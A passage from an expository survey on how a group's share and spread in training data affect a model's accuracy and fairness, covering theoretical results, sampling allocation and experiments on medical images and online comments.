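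But the same classifier is less accurate for members with the rare label in the narrow group than in the wide one. If that label stood for a disease, the classifier would miss 38% of the sick people in the narrow group and 33% in the wide group. A program that always predicted the common label would be 94% accurate on the narrow group, ten points more than this classifier, but would miss every sick person in it. The ratio of the two groups' accuracies also doesn't show how accurate the classifier is overall, since it is 1 whether both accuracies are 95% or 55%.

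Accuracy also does not measure how confident or well scaled the predictions are, whereas a loss does. Suppose two groups share a rule and have inputs with mean zero, with variance 1 in the majority and 1/4 in a minority that makes up 10% of the data. Given unlimited data, a linear model trained on the squared difference between its score and the $\pm1$ label finds the correct boundary, so accuracy is 100% in both groups and the ratio is 1. The squared loss is still 0.36 for the majority and 0.51 for the minority, because the minority's inputs are smaller and its scores lie closer to zero. The narrower group does better in the earlier example and worse in this one, partly because the measure is different.

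### Easy to predict, uninformative to learn from

A narrow group also had an advantage in least squares, because errors in the slopes affected its predictions less. But its examples provided little information about those slopes. For a similar reason, a group in the Teacher-Mixture model can be easier to predict even though its examples teach less.

Once a learner knows which label is common in a group, the most information it can gain from another label is that label's entropy. This is 0.32 bits for the narrow group in the table and 0.89 bits for the wide one. The narrow group's labels are predictable, which makes the group easy to classify but also means that its examples provide little information about where the boundary lies.

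This argument depends on the offset. If a group has mean zero and noise-free labels, halving all its inputs leaves the labels unchanged, so a narrow group contains as much information about the direction of the rule as a wide one. In least squares, where the labels are noisy, examples from a narrow group are less informative even with mean zero.

So a group's current accuracy doesn't reliably show whether more of its data would help. Replacing wide-group examples with narrow-group ones could remove much of the evidence about the boundary, and the narrow group's overall accuracy has little room to improve. Accuracy has more room to improve for its members with the rare label, but a random sample of 100 people contains only about six of them. Collecting more examples with that label would probably help them more than raising the group's share of the data.

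Men in CelebA may be such a group. Few of them are blond, so a classifier could be accurate on men overall and still recognize blond men poorly.

### When the groups have different rules

The advantage can pass to the wide group if the rules differ. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, analyse a Teacher-Mixture model trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each new example. They use the squared loss on $\pm1$ labels. With both means at zero and a small learning rate, the classifier ends up pointing in the direction of

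$$(1-p)\sqrt{\Delta_1}\,u_1 + p\sqrt{\Delta_2}\,u_2 .$$

Each group's pull on the classifier is its share of the training data times its standard deviation. Least squares with numerical labels would use the variance instead, because those labels grow with the inputs, while a class label is $\pm 1$ whatever the size of the input.

The formula gives the following accuracies when the cosine between the rules is 0.9 (an angle of about 26 degrees), the majority has variance 1, and data are unlimited.

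| Minority variance | Minority share $p$ | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 86% | 99% |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 88% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 95% | 90% |

When the groups follow different rules, equal accuracy requires a share of two thirds for the narrow minority but only one third for the wide one. When they share a rule but have an offset, the wide group might need more than its proportional share. These results don't conflict, because the first comes from fitting one classifier to two different rules and the second comes from lopsided labels. Real groups may have both an offset and different rules, so knowing which group is wider isn't enough to choose the mix.

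A later result for least squares also shows how little influence a small, narrow group can have. Bachoc and colleagues compare the model fitted to everyone with the model fitted to the majority alone, which they call the stereotypical predictor. They prove that the distance between them is at most

$$\frac{2\,\sigma_{\max}(n_2S_2)}{\sigma_{\min}(n_1S_1)}\,\big(1+\|\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2\|\big).$$

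The ratio compares the minority's count times its largest second moment in any direction with the majority's count times its smallest. The vectors $\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\theta_2$ are the fits to each group alone. If each group has the same second moment in every direction, we can calculate the shift exactly. With 900 majority examples of variance 1, adding 100 minority examples moves the fit 2.7% of the way towards the minority's own fit if their variance is 1/4, and 31% if it is 4.

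### Help from the other group

A classifier trained only on a minority group would have to learn from very few examples. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found positive transfer when the minority's rule is similar enough to the majority's, meaning that training on both groups makes predictions for the minority more accurate than training on its data alone.

To see where the gain comes from, suppose there are 100 measurements, 1,800 majority examples and 200 minority examples, all with mean zero and variance 1, and that training minimises the squared loss without a penalty. The minority's accuracy is then approximately as follows.

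| Cosine between the rules | Trained on the minority's 200 examples | Trained on all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 86% |
| 0.77 | 79% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 69% |

The classifier trained only on the minority estimates the right rule, but with a large random error, because 200 examples are few for 100 measurements. The pooled classifier has a much smaller random error, but it estimates mostly the majority's rule. It is the better choice until the two rules are about 40 degrees apart. With more minority data, this break-even angle would be smaller, so pooling helps most when the minority is very small.

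Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) treat a related problem rigorously in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. They study ridge regression on two groups, each with its own rule, its own label noise and any covariance matrix, and derive each group's risk from random-matrix theory rather than the replica method. They then compare the gap in risk between the groups when each has its own model with the gap when a single model serves both.

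Pooling the groups' training data can narrow the gap between their error rates. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, each digit was coloured red or green at random, then 5% of the red digits' labels and 25% of the green digits' labels were flipped. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different error rates. A single network trained on both colours performed about equally well on each, because the cleaner red examples helped it classify the green ones.

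But pooling can also widen the gap, even when the groups have equal shares of the data. In the regressions where the groups had different rules and different variances, the pooled model generally had the larger gap when it had more parameters than examples, and the smaller gap when it had fewer. When the minority varied in features that hardly varied in the majority, its risk could level off above the majority's as the model grew. These results are about errors in numerical predictions, so they don't directly predict a classifier's accuracy.

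### An advantage that changes during training

Training may stop before the classifier reaches its final direction. Jain and colleagues derive exact equations for every stage of training, and prove that simulations match them when $d$ is large.

When both means are zero and the rules are similar, the loss on the wide group falls faster at first. The ratio of the two initial speeds is close to the ratio of the standard deviations, and the groups' shares hardly affect it. The shares matter later because they affect how much each group influences the classifier's final direction. A wide minority can therefore be ahead early in training and behind at the end. If the groups also have an offset and lopsided labels, the larger, narrower group can lead first because the classifier quickly learns to guess that group's common label, and the lead then changes twice.

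An experiment tested this on networks that had to detect whether a handwritten digit was rotated. The digits 0 to 4 formed one group and 5 to 9 the other, and scaling the pixel values set each group's spread. One group had 10% of the data and a scale of 1, and the other had 90% and a scale of 0.2. The product of share and scale is 0.10 for the minority and 0.18 for the majority, so the minority should lead at first and the majority should lead at the end, which is what happened. On CIFAR-10, the losses of networks trained with different shares stayed almost identical for most of training and separated only near the end. Rebalancing could therefore appear to have no effect in a short trial run when it would have one later.

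Scaling the pixels changes a group's spread by a known factor, so it matches the theory more closely than the noise that Li and colleagues added to photographs. However, the theory assumes that training uses each example only once, while practitioners usually train on the same data many times.

Bachoc and colleagues measured how much longer a model takes to learn the minority in that more usual setting. They counted the passes through the data until training accuracy reached 90%, overall and for the minority. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 5,000 images in nine of the ten classes and fewer in the remaining class, which was the minority. Minority accuracy took 292% longer than overall accuracy to reach 90% when the minority had 50 images, 164% longer with 500 and 113% longer with 1,500. There was no delay with 4,000.

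The number of minority examples alone does not determine the delay. High-income women in census data and bluish pictures in satellite images each made up about 3% of the examples, but the first group needed 416% more training and the second only 45% more. The networks and tasks also differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of spread. In the census and CIFAR-10 experiments, every member of the minority had the same label, so part of the delay reflects a network's bias against predicting a rare label. Larger networks had shorter relative delays. On CIFAR-10 with 50 minority images, the delay was 450% for the smallest network and 145% for the largest.

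### Reweighting and coupled networks

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues examine two responses to unequal accuracy. One is to reweight the loss so that some examples count more than others. They could reduce several measures of unfairness by varying the weights, but weights that improved one measure could worsen another. Such conflicts are expected with groups whose labels have different frequencies. In the table for the narrow and wide groups, one group has higher overall accuracy but lower accuracy on the rare label.

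Their other proposal is to train one classifier per group and couple the two:

$$\hat L_1(w_1) + \hat L_2(w_2) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w_1-w_2\|^2 .$$

Here $\hat L_1$ and $\hat L_2$ are the training losses on each group's examples. If $\gamma=0$, the classifiers learn separately, and if it is very large, they become a single classifier. In between, each group has its own classifier, but the other group's data also influences it. In the transfer example with a cosine of 0.77, separate and pooled training both gave the minority 79% accuracy. Averaging the weights of the two separate classifiers raises this to 84%, because the average has less random error than the minority's classifier and less bias than the majority's. The penalty has a similar effect, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly each group's data influences the other's classifier.

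Sarao Mannelli and colleagues show in a theoretical analysis that coupling can improve the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But it requires a group label for each new person to decide which classifier to use, so a lender that is not allowed to use separate models for different groups could not adopt it.

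## Whom to sample when one predictor must serve two different groups

If a lender must use one model for groups that follow different rules, the model has to compromise between them. Someone must decide how much each group's errors should count and how many examples to collect from each group. Fallah and colleagues treat these as separate decisions. Ordinary training on pooled data combines them, because the minority's share $p$ determines both.

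### Which risks are attainable

Suppose the label in group $g$ is $x^\top\beta_g$ plus noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_g^2$. The majority's rule $\beta_1$ and the minority's rule $\beta_2$ may differ, and so may the groups' second-moment matrices $S_1$ and $S_2$. We can plot each linear model as a point, with its risk on the majority on one axis and its risk on the minority on the other.

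Most of these points are poor choices because some other model is better for everyone. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) define one predictor as dominating another if neither group's risk is higher, the gap between the groups is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is strictly smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the attainable risk pairs that no other attainable pair dominates. It includes the best choices for people who want to minimize the average risk, the worse-off group's risk or the gap.

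Suppose a model has one input, and the true slope is 1 in the majority and 2 in the minority. The input has mean zero in both groups, with variance 1 in the majority and 4 in the minority, and the noise variance is 1 in both. A model with slope $b$ then has risk $1+(b-1)^2$ in the majority and $1+4(b-2)^2$ in the minority. The frontier runs from $b=1$ to $b=2$. For any slope outside that range, some slope inside it gives both groups a lower risk without a wider gap. Within the range, any change in slope that lowers one group's risk raises the other's.

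The frontier can also include models that are worse for both groups. If the minority's noise variance is raised to 2.2, the minority's risk at its best slope, $b=2$, is 2.2, while the majority's is 2.0. Closing the gap requires overshooting to $b\approx2.12$, where both risks are 2.26. Liang and colleagues call such cases group-skewed and prove that concern for fairness can justify making both groups worse off only in these cases. Fallah and colleagues show that, in the linear model, skew cannot arise if the groups' noise variances are equal, or differ by no more than the loss from using the other group's rule. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not remove skew, because it does not make the labels less noisy.

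*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) estimates the frontier from data and develops large-sample tests, such as a test of how far an existing algorithm is from the fairest point. Fallah and colleagues study how much accuracy a planner loses when aiming for one chosen point with limited data.

### A compromise weighted by spread

To choose a point, the planner sets a welfare weight $\lambda$ on the minority's risk and $1-\lambda$ on the majority's, then minimises the weighted sum. At the minimum, the two groups' pulls on the slopes cancel:

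$$(1-\lambda)S_1(b-\beta_1)+\lambda S_2(b-\beta_2)=0 .$$

Solving for $b$ gives the best compromise,

$$b_\lambda=\big[(1-\lambda)S_1+\lambda S_2\big]^{-1}\big[(1-\lambda)S_1\beta_1+\lambda S_2\beta_2\big].$$

In the one-input case this is $(1+7\lambda)/(1+3\lambda)$. The next table shows the error that the compromise adds for each group, measured as the group's risk minus its noise variance.

| Welfare weight on the minority | Best slope | Cost to the majority | Cost to the minority |
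|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| 1/3 | 1.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.97 | 0.95 | 0.003 |

With equal weights, the best slope is 1.80 rather than the midpoint, 1.50, because the same error in the slope adds four times as much risk for the wider group. A slope of 1.50 would add 0.25 to the narrower group's risk and 1.00 to the wider group's, an average of 0.625 instead of 0.40. Equal weights also do not give the groups equal risks, which occur at $\lambda=1/3$. Putting more weight than that on the minority raises the majority's risk and widens the gap again, so $\lambda$ is not a measure of fairness.

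Economists have measured the same pull in real regressions. *Broken or Fixed Effects?* (Gibbons, Suárez Serrato and Urbancic, 2014) reanalysed a South African experiment that randomised the interest rates offered on small loans. The offers varied more for high-risk borrowers, who made up 78% of the sample but received 90% of the weight in the pooled slope. Low-risk borrowers made up 12.5% of the sample but received 4.4% of the weight. They responded far more strongly to the interest rate, with an estimated effect of −32.4, against −2.7 for the high-risk group. The pooled estimate was −4.4, whereas weighting the groups by their sample shares gives −7.0.

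A minority's share of the data can thus greatly overstate its influence on the model. Gibbons and colleagues treat this weighting by variance as a bias because they want the average effect across borrowers, but it is correct if the goal is to minimise squared prediction error.

### When the share is also the weight

Pooled training weights the minority's risk by $p$, its share of the training data. With unlimited data it converges to $b_p$, the best compromise for a planner who gives the minority's welfare the same weight. The table therefore also shows the effect of raising the minority's share. An increase from 10% to 50% moves the slope from 1.31 to 1.80, cuts the minority's excess risk from 1.92 to 0.16 and raises the majority's from 0.09 to 0.64.

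When the groups follow different rules, raising the minority share has the same effect whether minority examples replace majority examples or are added to them. When the groups shared a rule and had equal label noise, adding examples could not make predictions less precise for either group. With different rules, adding 800 minority examples to a dataset of 900 majority and 100 minority examples raises the majority's extra error from sharing a predictor almost sevenfold. Collecting a larger dataset with the same mix would not undo this increase, because the model would only estimate the new compromise between the two rules more precisely.

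The welfare weights determine whether the change is an improvement. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss rises from 0.28 to 0.59. With equal weights, it falls from 1.01 to 0.40.

Fallah and colleagues separate the weight from the share by averaging the training loss within each group first and then minimising

$$(1-\lambda)\hat R_1(b)+\lambda\hat R_2(b).$$

Let $p$ be the minority group's share of the training sample and $\lambda$ the weight its errors should get in the target. Compared with pooled training, reweighting to this target multiplies each minority example's loss by $\lambda/p$ and each majority example's by $(1-\lambda)/(1-p)$. Adding minority data then makes the estimate of the target more precise without changing the target. For example, a hospital could draw half its sample from a group that makes up 10% of its patients and still give that group's errors a weight of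 0.1.

### Dividing a fixed number of examples

Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the number of examples to take from each group is a question of precision. Jerzy Neyman answered a similar question for surveys in 1934, when he worked out how to divide a fixed number of interviews among the strata of a population to estimate its mean as precisely as possible. Each stratum should get interviews in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the answers within it. If one stratum holds 90% of the population with standard deviation 1 and the other holds 10% with standard deviation 3, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.3, so a quarter of the interviews should go to the small stratum.

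Fallah and colleagues first assume that the planner knows $S_1$ and $S_2$. This can be realistic where labels are expensive but inputs are not. A lender may have thousands of application files but know the outcome of only a few loans. The best method in the worst case is to fit each group separately by least squares and combine the two fits with the formula for $b_\lambda$, using the known matrices. In large samples, the planner's excess risk, meaning the weighted risk above that of $b_\lambda$, is approximately

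$$(1-\lambda)^2\frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_1}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(S_1S_\lambda^{-1}\big)+\lambda^2\frac{\sigma_2^2}{n_2}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(S_2S_\lambda^{-1}\big),\qquad S_\lambda=(1-\lambda)S_1+\lambda S_2 .$$

For a fixed total $n_1+n_2$, the minimum is at

$$\frac{n_2}{n_1}=\frac{\lambda\,\sigma_2}{(1-\lambda)\,\sigma_1}\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S_2S_\lambda^{-1})}{\operatorname{tr}(S_1S_\lambda^{-1})}} .$$

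The welfare weight replaces Neyman's stratum size, and the noise and the spread of the inputs together replace his standard deviation. If each group has the same variance in every direction, the square root is the ratio of the two standard deviations.

In the one-input case with equal welfare weights, two thirds of the examples should come from the wide minority. With 1,000 examples, that split gives an excess risk of 0.0009, compared with 0.0010 for 500 from each group and 0.0041 for 900 from the majority and 100 from the minority. Most of the gain comes from correcting a severe imbalance, and the exact ratio matters little after that.

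The wider group needs more examples, even though each one determines its own group's slope more precisely, because the compromise gives that slope more weight. With variance 4 instead of 1, the slope estimate has a quarter of the error variance, but its weight in the compromise is four times as large and enters the excess risk squared. At equal sample sizes, the wider group's slope error therefore contributes four times as much to the excess risk, and the square root of four gives the two-to-one ratio.

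The rule gives small groups less data than the calculation by Rolf and colleagues, which gave a 10% minority a quarter of the data even when the groups differed only in prevalence. For two equally noisy groups with the same spread and $\lambda=0.1$, the formula gives the minority 10%. Rolf and colleagues let part of each group's error depend on its own sample count, whereas a single shared predictor gives the minority's fitted slopes a weight of only a tenth, so errors in those slopes matter less.

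The excess risk in this setting does not depend on how far apart the rules are. Disagreement changes the best compromise and raises its risk, but does not make it harder to estimate. But the planner needs to use the known matrices in the right place. A plausible alternative replaces $S_g\beta_g$ in the formula for $b_\lambda$ with the sample average of input times label. The resulting estimate is also correct on average, but its error grows with the size of the slopes, and Fallah and colleagues prove that its worst-case excess risk is infinite.

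### When the spreads must be estimated

If the planner doesn't know $S_1$ and $S_2$, weighted least squares must use their sample versions, which creates an error even when the labels have no noise. For example, if the minority inputs in a sample happen to be more spread out than usual, the fit gives the minority's rule too much weight. The error grows with the distance between the two groups' rules, and it is zero when the rules are the same, since any weighting of two equal slopes gives the same answer.

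Fallah and colleagues call this part of the excess risk the bias term, although in a given sample it can push the model towards either group. For groups with standard deviations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ in every direction, and $\rho_\lambda^2=(1-\lambda)\rho_1^2+\lambda\rho_2^2$, it is of order

$$d\,\frac{\lambda^2(1-\lambda)^2\rho_1^4\rho_2^4}{\rho_\lambda^6}\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)\|\beta_1-\beta_2\|^2 .$$

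This term depends on the two counts in the same way, whatever the weight or the spread, so equal numbers minimise it. The best overall allocation lies between equal numbers and the Neyman-like ratio, and moves towards equal numbers as the two groups' rules diverge. The next table shows this for the one-input case with equal welfare weights, Gaussian inputs and 1,000 examples, using large-sample approximations.

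| Distance between the rules | Best minority share | Excess risk at that share | Excess risk at $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.0009 | 0.0041 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.0014 | 0.0055 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.0138 | 0.0397 |

These amounts are small compared with the loss from the compromise itself. With the rules a distance of 1 apart, even the poor allocation adds only 0.0055 to an average loss of 0.40. Changing the welfare weight from 0.1 to 0.5 would change the minority's loss by 1.76. For a simple model with plenty of data, the planner should therefore consider the weight first. The allocation matters more as the number of inputs grows, because both parts of the excess risk grow roughly in proportion to it.

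### Who bears the estimation error

The average risk over the groups does not show how much each group loses from limited data. When the matrices are known, the same error in the slopes affects both groups, and each group's expected risk rises by the size of that error, measured on the group's own inputs. In the one-input case, the increase is therefore four times as large for the minority as for the majority, whatever the sample sizes, including when they are equal. If the groups had the same spread, their expected increases would be equal even with 900 examples from one and 100 from the other.

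In any single sample, estimation error can change each group's risk much more than it changes the average. Suppose the best slope is 1.80 and the estimate is 1.82, a typical error for 1,000 well-allocated examples. The majority's risk rises by 0.032 and the minority's falls by 0.030, while their average rises by only 0.001. The average barely changes because $b_\lambda$ minimises it, but $b_\lambda$ doesn't minimise either group's own risk. At most one group can gain from the estimation error in a given sample. Fallah and colleagues prove that each group has nearly an even chance of gaining when samples are large and the groups' inputs have the same variance in every direction.

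When the spreads must be estimated, the gains and losses no longer cancel out over repeated samples. With 900 majority examples, 100 minority examples and equal welfare weights, the minority's sample variance is less reliable than the majority's. Overestimating it also raises the total weight in the formula's denominator, which limits the shift towards the minority's rule more than the shift away from it is limited when the variance is underestimated. On average, the slope is about 0.0025 too close to the majority's rule. Compared with the intended compromise, the minority's expected risk rises by about 0.013, while the majority's falls by about 0.002. With 500 examples from each group, the minority's expected risk rises by only about 0.003 and the majority's hardly changes.

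Fallah and colleagues bound this transfer between groups and find that, near the ends of the frontier, the bound is larger for the group with the lower welfare weight. They also prove a guarantee that holds for every weight at once, so a planner can compare fitted models before choosing $\lambda$. This guarantee controls each group's risk rather than the weighted average, so its error shrinks only with the square root of each group's sample size, and a shortage of data from either group weakens it.

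### Simulations and logistic regression

The simulations used two Gaussian groups with 15 input variables. When each group had 30 examples and the standard deviations were 1 and 2.5, estimation error raised risk more, on average, for the group with the larger standard deviation. When the groups had 50 and 30 examples and equal standard deviations, it raised both risks by about the same amount. For Gaussian inputs, the upper bounds require at least six examples per input variable, or 90 in each group here, so the unequal effect seems to appear in smaller samples than the theory covers.

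Fallah and colleagues also looked for the point on the true frontier nearest to each fitted model. When the intended weight was low or high, the nearest point corresponded to a less extreme weight. This is partly due to geometry. If the target is the best model for one group alone, any error raises that group's risk, so the nearest point on the frontier favours that group less.

Another simulation varied the share of examples drawn from the first group. With known covariances, excess risk was lowest when this share was about 71%, close to the predicted 73%. The difference may arise because the exact formula for Gaussian inputs contains $n_g-d-1$ instead of $n_g$, which moves the best share slightly towards one half. With unknown covariances, the best share moved towards one half as the two groups' rules grew further apart, as expected from the bias term.

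An appendix extends the analysis to generalised linear models, including logistic regression. In large samples, the planner's excess risk again has one part due to noisy labels and another that disappears when the two groups' rules agree, and a transfer between the groups cancels in the weighted average. This result is weaker than the linear one because it assumes a fixed number of bounded inputs and group counts that grow at the same rate, and it has no matching lower bound.

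Logistic regression also changes the compromise itself. If the slopes of 1 and 2 describe logistic rules, with Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and 4 and equal welfare weights, the slope that minimises the average cross-entropy is about 1.42, compared with 1.80 in least squares. Many inputs in the wider group lie where the sigmoid is nearly flat, so a slope of 1.42 predicts their labels almost as well as a slope of 2. The wider group therefore has less influence on the slope here, though with more input variables it could still strongly influence the direction of the weight vector.

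### What the worst case leaves out

A worst-case result identifies the method with the smallest maximum error over a class of populations, but that method may not be the best one for the population at hand. When the covariances are known, the class allows the two groups' rules to be arbitrarily far apart, so the recommended method estimates each group's slopes from that group's examples alone. It therefore gives up any help the majority's data could provide.

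The recommended method can do much worse than ordinary pooled training when the groups' rules are similar. Suppose there are ten inputs with variance 1 in both groups, noise variance 1, 900 majority and 100 minority examples, and equal welfare weights. If the groups share a rule, the recommended method has an excess risk of 0.028, compared with 0.010 for pooled training. Following the allocation rule, a planner would sample 500 examples from each group, which lowers the recommended method's excess risk to 0.010, but pooled training achieves that at any minority share. Pooled training does better until the distance between the groups' rules is about 0.3. It is therefore worth checking whether those rules differ enough to matter before following the allocation rule.

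The allocation formulas also come from bounds that are tight only up to constant factors. For the bias term, the upper bound assumes that a group's variances in different directions differ by at most a factor of three. The lower bound requires at least $16d^2$ examples from each group, or 3,600 with 15 inputs. The formulas assume that every example costs the same. If a minority example costs four times as much to collect as a majority one, the ratio $n_2/n_1$ that minimises the same excess risk under a fixed budget is half as large.

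With three or more groups, much of the estimation theory still applies, but the meaning of the frontier is less clear because the gap could be either the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups or the average difference over all pairs. These measures can rank predictors differently. Fallah and colleagues leave open when minimizing a weighted average of the groups' risks still reaches every point on the frontier.

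## Medical images and online comments: when a group's share changes its accuracy

Experiments on real data give mixed results on how much a group's share matters. Some models do clearly worse on a group that is missing from their training data, while others do just as well without it, or slightly better. To explain this, Alloula, Jones and colleagues argue in *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (2025), the revised and retitled version of their paper, that the share matters most when the model's internal features already differ between the groups. A developer can measure this difference, they say, before collecting more data.

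### Chest X-rays of men and women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) made an early case for balanced data in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained a convolutional network to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Women supplied 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images. Each disease had the same number of images from men as from women, so changing the share of women did not change how common the diseases were. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random patient with the disease higher than one without it.

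Over 20 random splits of the data, networks trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even with a quarter of the images, the minority sex had a significantly lower average AUC than under balanced training. But raising a sex's share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference, so beyond the halfway point, an extra image from the same sex helped about as much as one from the other sex. In the least-squares example with offset groups, most of the gain also came before the minority reached half of the data. Larrazabal and colleagues found the same tendency with two other networks and in CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays.

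Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two collections to study why networks often did worse on women. One suggested explanation was that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed. They trained networks on training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women. They used only one image per patient because some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184 images and could dominate the training.

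A group's share of the training images affected its AUC, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain the gap between the sexes. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in the NIH images, the networks did better on men even when every training image showed a woman. In CheXpert, the pattern for pneumothorax was reversed. Cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, did not close the gap. When Weng and colleagues trained networks for pneumothorax on one collection and tested them on the other, a large gap appeared only in tests on NIH images, wherever the training images came from. This suggests that the gap comes from the NIH test images or their labels, so changing the training mix seems unlikely to close it.

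The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that as each group's share of the training data rises from 0 to 100%, its AUC rises from 0.78 to 0.81 for women and from 0.86 to 0.89 for men. Both groups then benefit from a larger share, but the model still does better on men at every mix. A group's share can therefore affect its results even when balancing the data does not close the gap.

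### Male scans and female kidneys

A stronger challenge to balance came from a study of models that outline organs in abdominal CT scans. In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) trained models on scans from only one sex, using equally large training sets for each, and tested them on both. The scans came from two public collections, TotalSegmentator and AMOS. They graded each outline by its Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes, so a perfect match scores 1.

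The average Dice scores for kidneys in TotalSegmentator were as follows.

| Patients in the test | Kidney | Trained on the same sex | Trained on the other sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Right | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Men | Left | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Women | Right | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Women | Left | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Models had to be trained on male scans to do well on men, but they seemed to do better on women when trained without female scans. In AMOS, the model trained only on men was also significantly better at outlining women's left kidneys, though by only about 1%.

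Čevora and colleagues suggest that the male scans were more varied. In the TotalSegmentator training data, left kidney volume had a standard deviation of 80 millilitres among men and 69 among women. This would fit the least-squares result for a narrow minority, which did best when all the data came from the wider group. The model here is a deep network rather than a linear regression, but the same reasoning applies, because a model that has learned from kidneys of many sizes can probably handle a narrower range.

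Their results for age fit this explanation badly. In both collections, models trained on people over 70 outlined the left kidneys of people under 50 better than models trained on people under 50 did. Yet the older patients' left kidneys varied less in volume. The standard deviation was 69 millilitres for the older patients and 82 for the younger ones in TotalSegmentator, and 41 and 43 in AMOS. Older kidneys may still vary more in shape or texture. The training sets also had only 80 to 380 scans, so a few unusual patients could affect the results. The experiments show that matching the training data to the patients by sex or age doesn't guarantee the best performance for them, but they are much weaker evidence about why.

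### When the task is harder for one group

Equal shares can also be the wrong target if one group is harder to classify. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) simulated healthy and diseased patients of each sex, drawing each of the four groups from its own Gaussian distribution. They made the task harder for women by flipping up to half of the women's labels. As they flipped more labels, the best training mix contained a larger share of women. The mix with the smallest performance gap between the sexes also had the highest overall accuracy.

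In the least-squares example with unequal noise, by contrast, extra examples from the noisier group made predictions worse for everyone. Both groups in that example had the same distribution of inputs, so the model could learn everything from the majority's clean examples that it could learn from the noisy ones. In the simulation by Claucich and colleagues, the clouds lie in different places, so clean male examples carry less information about where to draw the boundary among the women. Noise in a group's data is therefore a reason to collect more of it only if other groups cannot supply the same information.

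On real images, Claucich and colleagues called a group harder if a network trained on equal numbers from each group was less accurate on it. For lung opacity in CheXpert, women were slightly harder, and the best mix they found was 60% women. For blond hair in the CelebA photographs, men were harder, and a mix of 80% men narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women by 3.4 percentage points while overall accuracy rose by 0.45%. If half of the test photographs showed men and the 0.45% means percentage points, accuracy rose by about 2.2 points for men and fell by about 1.3 for women. Li and colleagues had found that accuracy for men in the same collection fell when their share rose. But they apparently did not hold hair colour fixed, whereas Claucich and colleagues began with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people of each sex.

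Calling one group "harder" describes the gap here but doesn't explain it. The researchers acknowledge that a gap could also arise with equal numbers from each group because one group's examples vary less. They also trained up to 20 networks from different starting weights and averaged the predictions, which improved accuracy for both sexes without changing the data.

### Predicting the effect from a curve

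A developer would like to know which of these outcomes to expect before collecting anything. Rolf and colleagues approached the question by fitting a curve in which each group's loss depends on its own count $n_g$ and the total $n$:

$$\text{loss of group } g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-a_g} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-b_g} + \delta_g .$$

The exponents $a_g$ and $b_g$ set how fast each part of the loss shrinks as the loss approaches the constant $\delta_g$. If $\sigma_g$ is near zero, examples from the group reduce its loss no more than examples from other groups do. The best mix of groups differed across the five datasets used to fit the curve. In a set of skin images, leaving out every image from one source raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905. The curve cannot reproduce this result because it assumes that extra data never makes the model worse.

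The curve has five unknowns per group and requires many training runs. When Alloula and colleagues fitted it to chest X-rays, the estimate of $\tau_g$ for one sex was about 3,137, with a standard deviation of nearly 14,000. This is probably because the loss for that group hardly changed with its share, so there was no curve to fit. They used straight lines instead, which are cruder but give stable estimates.

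### Eleven mixes and a fixed budget

They first train a network on a random part of a dataset, in which the groups appear in their natural proportions. They then continue training, or fine-tune, on 11 datasets in which one group's share ranges from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The total number of fine-tuning examples stays fixed, so adding examples from one group means removing examples from the rest. In the main experiments, fine-tuning adjusts only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction.

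| Dataset | What the model predicts | Network | Fine-tuning examples | Attributes that define the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Whether a handwritten digit is even or odd | Small convolutional network | 24,000 | Colour; digit value |
| MIMIC-CXR | Fluid around the lungs in a chest X-ray | DenseNet-121 | 22,353 | Sex, age, race, X-ray view, scanning procedure and five others |
| HAM10000 | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Vision transformer | 3,184 | Sex, age, place on the body, source of the image |
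| Civil Comments | Whether an online comment is toxic | BERT, a language model | 24,000 | Mention of gender, race, religion or sexual orientation; year |

For each attribute, the researchers also recorded a slope, which is the change in a group's accuracy along the fitted line as its share goes from 0 to 1, averaged over the two groups. A slope of 0.10 means a gain of ten percentage points. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on examples with the condition and the accuracy on examples without it. As a control, the researchers split each dataset at random into two groups that should not differ.

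| Attribute | Slope, last layer only | Slope, whole network |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, race | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0.001 | 0.004 |
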